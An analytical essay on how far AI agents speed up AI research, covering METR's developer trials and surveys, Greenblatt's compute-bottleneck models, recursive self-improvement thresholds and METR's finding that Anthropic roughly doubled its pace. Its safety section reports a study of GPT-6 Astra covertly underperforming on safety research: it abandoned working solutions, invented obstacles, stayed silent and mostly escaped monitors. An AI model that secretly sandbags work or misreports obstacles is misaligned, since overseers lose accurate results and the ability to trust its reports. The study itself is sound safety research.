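The top row comes from Amdahl's law. The middle row, the uplift in value, assumes that the engineer's output is worth the square root of documents times code changes, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. METR shows that the uplift in value lies between the other two figures if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly.

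The bottom row can be very misleading. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that somebody does only because AI has made it easy. METR's staff have had agents draw maps of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If an agent does such a job 20 times faster than a person would, the uplift on new work rises sharply, but the value of the work may hardly change.

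How much people gain by shifting their effort depends on how well one kind of work can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and high for butter and margarine. If code and the rest of research are like left and right shoes, Amdahl's law holds exactly. The closer they are to butter and margarine, the more a researcher gains by producing extra code.

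### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024. In July, Kwa tried to work out the uplift from that figure alone, using four assumptions:

1. Researchers spent half their time on code before they had agents.
2. A line of code is worth as much now as it was then.
3. Agents don't help with anything except code.
4. Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

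With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.83. One would expect a different elasticity to change the answer a lot, but it hardly does:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers will spend less time coding as coding gets faster. Only an enormous speedup could then explain eight times as much code, and it would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup could explain the same output. The uplift is nearly 3 in both cases.

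Kwa's reasoning also counts against applying Amdahl's law strictly to Anthropic. If code were useful only in a fixed proportion to other work, sensible researchers would at most have doubled their code output. They increased it eightfold, so either code can replace some other work or much of the new code is of little use.

There are good reasons to suspect the latter. In METR's first trial with software developers, those who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though this estimate is very uncertain. Kwa corrects for this, assumes agents help less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that about half of what remains after correcting for wordiness might have very little value. Anthropic would then be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code,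 and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 1.6.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure more than tripled again by the middle of 2026. This is a strong argument that wordiness isn't the cause, but it doesn't show that the extra code was valuable, because agents could have been producing more and more unimportant code. Some of the code is also for products rather than research. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is possible but seems a bit high for research.

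### Why people misjudge their own speed

People have been very bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, so asking researchers how much agents help them would be simpler but unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing AI on some of their tasks and forbidding it on others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*.

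The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown result is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect or even slowed the developers down.

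METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which was presumably easier after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

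Some of this had happened in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. If others did the same, even the original estimate of a 19% slowdown may have made AI look less useful than it was.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times faster, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. A gap like this would appear if people were doing a lot of Cadillac tasks.

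Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the trial that found a slowdown was running. The trial studied different people, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the respondents' estimates. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could check the public work of only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

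The survey mostly reached people outside the labs, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR recommends that labs ask managers about the value their teams produce, because managers may be less biased than people judging their own work.

### What a fourfold uplift would mean

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some Cadillac tasks. It still thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

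Greenblatt thinks it was much lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which he wrote in April, complains that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey and hadn't said what it meant by productivity. A fourfold uplift could mean at least three things:

- Serial uplift: AI is as useful as having everybody work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
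- Parallel uplift: AI is as useful as having four times as many equally good employees.
- Current-work uplift: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

A serial uplift is worth more than a parallel one of the same size, because one person's train of thought is hard to divide among four people. Current-work uplift is the easiest to achieve, since people may have chosen many of last week's tasks because AI was good at them.

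Greenblatt's own guess, made with low confidence, was that Anthropic's serial uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. If he came to believe it was 4, his median forecast for AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. So if Anthropic meant serial uplift, it would be making a large claim, and the poll is too weak to support it.

### Experiments need computing power

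A researcher who thinks of ten good ideas in a week may have enough chips to test only three. Greenblatt therefore estimates progress from both the speed of a lab's staff and its experiment compute, the computing power it spends on testing ideas:

algorithmic progress = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Each term is a multiple of its level without AI. If both quadruple, algorithmic progress is four times as fast, but if only the staff speed up, it is about 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt also thinks that only two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which agents don't speed up in this model:

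AI progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

The table applies both formulas to different estimates of uplift, keeping experiment compute the same.

| Serial uplift to staff | Where the figure comes from | Algorithmic progress | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66 times | 1.44 times |
| 4 | Anthropic's poll | 2.14 times | 1.76 times |
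| 5.3 | Uplift needed to double AI progress | 2.50 times | 2.00 times |

Anthropic disagrees with the last row. It said that doubling its overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If it meant the fourfold uplift, that would be about 40-fold. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe, and judging by the formulas, he seems to be right unless computing power limits research far more than he thinks.

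The exponents are mostly a matter of judgement. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the labour exponent. With a fourfold uplift, AI progress would be 1.3 times as fast if the exponent is 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast if it is 0.7.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this with data rather than judgement, using records of four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so better agents could speed up research without more chips. Their other model accounted for experiments needing more computing power as frontier models grow. There, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was close to zero, which would make extra labour almost useless without extra chips.

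We can't tell from the data which model is right. Much depends on whether small experiments reliably predict results in large AI models. If they do, a lab can test many more of its agents' ideas with the same chips.

Experiment compute also grows for reasons unrelated to agents. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's exponents raises research input about 1.6-fold, the same increase as from an uplift of 2.5. So if a lab gets much more research done than it did a year ago, new chips might have contributed as much as agents.

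### Agents that can do a day's work

Greenblatt had made a similar argument in 2025, when some people at the labs expected AI progress to speed up enormously once agents could do a day's work. He imagined agents that succeeded half the time on self-contained engineering tasks that would take a lab's own staff eight hours.

He guessed that such agents would make engineers about twice as productive. Engineering is most but not all of a lab's research labour, so the labour as a whole would speed up about 1.6-fold. Labour is only one input to research, so research would speed up about 1.3-fold. Research is only part of what drives AI progress, so progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Even a fourfold gain for engineers would make AI progress only 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt thought those numbers were generous, and his central guess was 1.15.

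He checked this by drawing a curve from the present to the point when AI could replace a lab's best programmers, which he assumed was five years away. He guessed that AI was speeding up progress by 5% in 2025 and would make it 3.6 times as fast by that point. On that curve, progress would be only about 30% faster after two years, even though faster progress would bring better agents sooner.

Greenblatt thought agents would make some difference. On the same curve, AI would replace the programmers after about three and a half years instead of five, but much of the time saved would come near the end.

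His central guess now looks too low. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, so they were still a little worse than the ones he imagined. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic may have better agents than OpenAI, and METR's finding has limits, but a speedup of nearly 2 is far above 1.15.

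Greenblatt had estimated a 15% chance that such agents would more than double the pace. About half of that came from the possibility that agents would contribute something other than ordinary research labour, such as huge amounts of training data. At least one lab was trying this. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, one of its employees described using internal AI tools to create around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than one person could have built without them.

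### Four ways it could go

The workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations, who disagreed about where automated research leads. CSET found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of it in mind:

- Explosion: agents do a growing share of the research, and each improvement helps them automate more. The boost to productivity goes from 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond.
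- Fizzle: agents take over just as much of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so AI's abilities level off.
- Amdahl's law: agents never learn some parts of the job, such as inventing whole new research programmes, and those parts set the pace.
- Expanding pie: whenever agents take over a task, researchers find that further progress needs some new kind of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

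CSET concluded that new data might not settle the argument, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025, for instance, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could conclude that they lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software that the labs would soon fix. If agents automate a larger share of tasks each year, an optimist will expect the rest to follow, and a sceptic will answer that agents have only been doing the tasks that are easy to describe and check.

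This seems too pessimistic about settling some of the disagreements. If agents free up half of researchers' time, a lab could record how the researchers use it. Under Amdahl's law they would spend it on existing bottlenecks, such as code review, whereas if the range of useful work is expanding, they would spend it on work that didn't exist before. It is much harder to tell early on whether progress will explode or fizzle, because agents do a growing share of the work in both cases.

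### When the feedback sustains itself

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating or fizzles out depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback has to be for progress to keep getting faster even if the lab stops adding staff and chips. Automating all of the research wouldn't guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the agents improve.

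In their simplest version, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because labs' research inputs and the efficiency of their algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure a model's ability with Epoch AI's index, on which a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points.

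For the loop to keep going, those 0.065 points have to increase research effort by at least 1%, which then improves the algorithms by another 1%. Each full point therefore has to increase research effort by about 15%. If a point adds only 9%, the first 1% improvement leads to another of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.3%, and the improvements keep shrinking toward zero.

The 9% is their rough estimate of the uplift each point has actually added. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If uplift rose from nothing to Anthropic's fourfold figure over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high. Kwa's figure of 2.5 gives about 6% per point, and Greenblatt's 1.55 gives less than 3%. All three percentages also overstate the gain in research effort, because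 research effort includes computing power as well as labour.

So the feedback probably wasn't strong enough on average over that period, but it could have become stronger recently. If the first 12 points had doubled researchers' output and the last four had doubled it again, each of those last four would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

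The threshold is also very uncertain. One cited estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2, and each point would need to add only about 7%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If inputs are now growing much faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

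In a METR note (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how strongly better models speed up algorithmic progress, which labs could help to measure by publishing how they divide their research spending.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use part of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Soon the other accounts for nearly all the compute, and further improvements hardly matter. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the algorithms instead of the researchers. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If training code already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

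Agents may also run out of easy improvements, as they quickly did on the NanoGPT speedrun. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples.

Money could keep the acceleration going after the easy improvements run out. A better model brings in more revenue, which the lab spends on chips to train an even better model. This loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build, but it doesn't require agents to have good ideas.

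### What a one-year lead is worth

To see what early adoption adds, imagine two labs with the same staff, chips and knowledge. One gets agents on 1 January and the other gets them a year later. Without agents, each lab makes 12 months of ordinary progress in a year. The table uses Greenblatt's formulas and assumes the agents don't improve during the year.

| Serial uplift from agents | Early lab's progress in the year | Its lead at the end | Time the other lab then needs to make up that progress |
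|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 14.2 months | 2.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 2.5 | 17.2 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 21.1 months | 9.1 months | 5.2 months |

With an uplift of 2.5, the early lab ends the year 5.2 months ahead. If both labs had adopted agents on 1 January, both would have made 17.2 months of progress. A year's head start in adoption therefore gives a lab much less than a year's lead in AI, even if agents quadruple what people produce.

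Whether the early lab keeps its lead depends on the strength of the feedback. Both labs now have agents, but the early lab is working on harder problems with the same number of chips. If the feedback is below the threshold, the early lab's better agents won't fully make up for the added difficulty, and the other lab will slowly catch up. If it is above the threshold, the early lab's lead will grow. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests the lead will shrink. The other lab can also learn from the early lab's products, though the early lab might use its extra revenue to buy more chips.

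Every leading lab's rivals had agents in 2026, so a more realistic example has both labs using agents, but one with a better model. Suppose that for four months, about as long as Anthropic had Mythos before the public did, one lab's model gives an uplift of 2.5 and its rival's gives 1.55. The first lab makes about 5.7 months of progress and the second about 4.7, so the better model adds about one month of progress.

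A bank that adopts agents late doesn't fall behind the way a lab would, because it isn't competing to build the next model. Its agents also get better sooner because the labs adopted theirs first. If every lab starts using agents a year before any bank does, and the uplift is 2.5, the models available to banks when they start will be about five months further along than if the labs had waited too.

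## What has been measured about the pace of AI research

In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR concluded that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. The assessment is the most detailed attempt yet by outsiders to measure how fast a lab is progressing rather than how much work its agents do. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

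### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, headcounts, spending on agents, and attempts to credit progress to individual staff. They also interviewed about 15 people, but not about especially sensitive topics.

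*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how well those models performed.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. That risk is probably the most serious problem, because it applies to any evaluator that needs a lab's permission to see internal information.

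### One score from many tests

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can track AI progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's index combines many tests by estimating a difficulty for each one and an ability for each model:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

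Here k is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Models take overlapping sets of tests, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

On this curve, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more ability than going from 50% to 90%, so a small change in a score near the top means a large change in the estimate of a model's ability. On a test with 100 questions, one more correct answer changes that estimate about 18 times as much at 98% as at 50%. METR notes that Anthropic's models are getting close to the top of more and more of the tests, so this problem affects the most recent scores.

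METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts that includes redrawn versions of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. In 12 months, Anthropic's models gained what would have taken almost 23 months at the earlier pace.

### How firm the 1.9 is

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. It doesn't account for the possibility that METR chose the wrong models to include or made the wrong assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of those choices fitted the data about equally well.

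METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The measured acceleration also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

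Those newer models also help distinguish a lasting speedup at Anthropic from one very good model. With only the public models, a single jump at Mythos was plausible. METR thinks the later models make a lasting change more likely. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. That would be a smaller lasting acceleration than 1.9 times, which matters for forecasts because the jump might never happen again.

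A lab can also seem to progress faster just because it finishes models more often. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* deals with this by preparing the data in four ways and fitting eight growth curves to each version. One of the four fills in the dates between record-setting models, so that a burst of releases isn't mistaken for faster progress. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, so its recent data need this kind of check.

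METR's overall judgement of "around twice" is based on both the index and internal evidence that the public can't see. Most, but not all, of the people on the project agreed with the judgement.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Part of its reasoning is public. Models improve when labs train them with more computing power or better methods and data. If Anthropic's training compute had begun to grow faster in late 2025, its models would have improved faster even without agents. METR had the company's figures and is confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause.

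Several things could explain the better methods. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use of Claude had grown about fivefold in a year, so researchers may have had much more computing power for experiments. The company also hired a lot of people, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how large AI's share was.

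Mythos Preview is evidence against crediting the whole year's speedup to AI. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify in that model came from human research rather than AI assistance, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If the title is right, the model brought at least six months of extra progress. METR's 1.9 implies about 11 extra months over the whole year. If the two calculations measure progress in roughly the same way, which they may not, about half of the extra progress came with a model whose identifiable gains Anthropic credited to people. METR's 80% could still be right for October 2026, the date it describes, but it shouldn't be applied to the whole year.

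Agents sped up research mostly by helping people do it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. A person still chooses the idea and decides what the result means. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

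This agrees with Anthropic's automation index, on which none of the company's research rated as fully autonomous in August. It also means a lab doesn't need an autonomous researcher to get a large speedup. Agents that implement and run experiments under direction may be enough.

Staff gave much larger numbers for their own work. In October, they said in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

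### Was Anthropic just catching up?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers an explanation that doesn't involve agents. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

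Each lab has doubled its pace once. Nobody thinks coding agents caused OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which caused OpenAI's doubling, may also have caused Anthropic's a year or so later.

This is a good objection. It fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, and explains why Anthropic's earlier pace may have been a poor baseline. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. Raising the baseline for Anthropic's pace before October 2025 by 25% would reduce the increase from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold.

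The later unreleased models don't settle the matter. They count against a single jump at Mythos, but nostalgebraist also expects a lasting increase in pace. METR did see internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the acceleration in October. Its reasons may be excellent, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted them. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the full version.)

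The next year should help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level if the company has just had its reasoning-model speedup, but keep rising if better agents are driving progress. METR says some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

### What METR could have missed

METR saw material it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public report gives METR's overall conclusions without much of the evidence behind them, and it has no forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, ETV Bharat reports.

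METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic had also withheld some of the data METR asked for.

Like most measures of AI progress, the index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check. Models that do very well on such tasks failed badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations. Epoch AI also thinks that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. METR's doubling is therefore in how fast models improve at clear, gradable tasks, and their research judgement could be improving much more slowly.

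METR says that growth on the index has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. A model that goes from finishing 80% of a job to finishing all of it may gain only a few points on the index, but the person who used to finish the job saves a lot of time.

### Faster than almost anyone expected

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Todd wrote in the spring that it was too early to tell whether AI was accelerating its own development. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, because progress depends heavily on computing power and easy improvements run out.

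Greenblatt's numbers are not quite comparable with METR's figure of 2, because his cover only AI's contribution. In the table, AI's part is assumed to be 80% of the acceleration in each case, although METR gave that share only for its overall judgement. The last column is calculated with Greenblatt's formulas, assuming experiment compute is unchanged.

| Anthropic's pace, compared with before | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Uplift to staff that would produce it |
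|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 9.3 times |

Greenblatt's estimate was right if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range, but far too low if METR's central estimate is correct. In that case, Anthropic would have needed about the fourfold uplift he found so hard to believe in April to reach its October pace.

Cotra thinks the necessary uplift is larger still, perhaps tenfold. Her starting assumptions resemble Greenblatt's and imply an uplift of between four and nine. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at double speed, each further improvement takes more work, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Her estimate is surprisingly close, in her view, to the 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls. But it depends on a chain of rough assumptions, and the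 polls are too weak to confirm it.

Anthropic's public estimates had been lower than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2x; Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

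### When Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the faster progress, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

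In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report a few days later and thought the company had already met the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the model had not met it, though the company was uncertain. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

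Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible, because one was about a single model and the other was about where Anthropic expected its research to go. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement therefore isn't a second measurement of a doubling. It shows that people who could read all the redacted evidence took a doubling seriously enough to put it in a securities filing. But a careful company should declare a threshold like this early, and the policy lets it do so on expectations alone.

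### How forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

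The revised forecast was based mainly on the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Cotra relies on the same estimate when she argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Because both forecasts moved for the same reason, they are not independent evidence. If Anthropic was mostly catching up with OpenAI, both will have moved too far.

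Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the trend in Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI performs. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending the trend is risky because a modest improvement in Claude can move many tasks at once past the cutoff for being counted as done by AI.

Naam thinks forecasts like these confuse benchmarks with real work. According to Naam, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the original AI 2027 scenario or METR's time-horizon chart would predict. This is a serious problem for forecasts of full automation based on benchmark scores. But it doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

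All of these forecasts depend on the acceleration continuing. A lab that keeps improving its models at twice the old pace makes two years' worth of progress each year, but the very short timelines depend on the speedup growing to three or four times the old pace as the agents improve. METR considers that growth a significant risk, but no one has measured it yet.

### Safety research may not speed up as much

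METR's index measures what models can do but not progress in making them safe. Agents might speed up capabilities research and safety research by different amounts.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

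The tasks were matched, so the gap can't come from safety research being harder. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and grew during reinforcement learning, but it didn't find the exact cause. Some of the doubts were reasonable. Safety researchers sometimes teach a model to evade monitors in order to improve the monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right.

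A hidden drop in the quality of an agent's work is much worse for a lab than a refusal, because the researcher may conclude that a promising safety method doesn't work. When an agent refuses, the researcher knows to do the job or rewrite the request. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the hidden drops.

The experiment shows that one agent can help with two kinds of research to different degrees even when the programming is the same. It doesn't show how much slower OpenAI's safety research became. Completing three eighths fewer graded items isn't the same as producing three eighths less research, and staff can give the work to an older model or describe it differently.

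Anthropic's data suggest the opposite, at least for how much agents are used. In July, safety research accounted for about 12% of the computing power for AI-run research, twice its share of AI R&D as a whole, so Anthropic isn't keeping its agents away from safety work. These figures don't measure how well the agents do that work, since an agent that sabotages an experiment also uses computing power.

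Nobody outside the company has verified those shares. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Safety research might gain less from agents, even perfectly willing ones, because so much of it is hard to grade. Anthropic's agents beat its researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model, but people had written a scoring rubric for them. No such rubric exists for deciding whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of. If agents double the pace of gradable work and do little for the rest, a lab could fall behind on safety without moving any researchers or chips away from it.

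### One lab and no comparison group

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI publishes a lot about how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed, but it hasn't let outsiders make a similar estimate of how fast its models are improving. Even the figures on agent use are poor for Google DeepMind and Meta.

nostalgebraist sees just one speedup for OpenAI, in 2024, even though OpenAI's researchers are extremely heavy users of agents. The lack of a second speedup is only weak evidence that agents don't help. The median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents in January 2026, and models take months to build and release, so the effect of the summer's heavy use may not have reached public models yet. OpenAI may also have better models that outsiders can't see.

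It is also hard to know how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting agents early. Anthropic hired people, bought chips, improved its reinforcement learning and gave its staff better agents, all within about a year. There is no similar lab to compare it with that made the other changes without adopting the agents. The acceleration also began in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes were important, so agents can't be the only reason it started.

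METR's finding is evidence that a lab can speed up AI progress by using agents heavily, but the speedup doesn't depend on adopting them before other employers do. Anthropic's researchers would still have been able to test more ideas if every bank and insurer had adopted agents on the same day as Anthropic. Whether the speedup puts a lab ahead of its rivals depends on what those rivals have, and most of Anthropic's rivals have agents too.

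Anthropic's new 14-day rule, which delays access to a model for capabilities researchers but not safety researchers, could provide a small test of whether the model speeds up research. Anthropic could count the experiments each group finishes during the wait and in the two weeks after it. If the capabilities researchers speed up relative to the safety researchers once they get the model, the model is probably the reason. This would be much better evidence than an emoji poll, though two weeks is too short to see an effect on the next generation of models.
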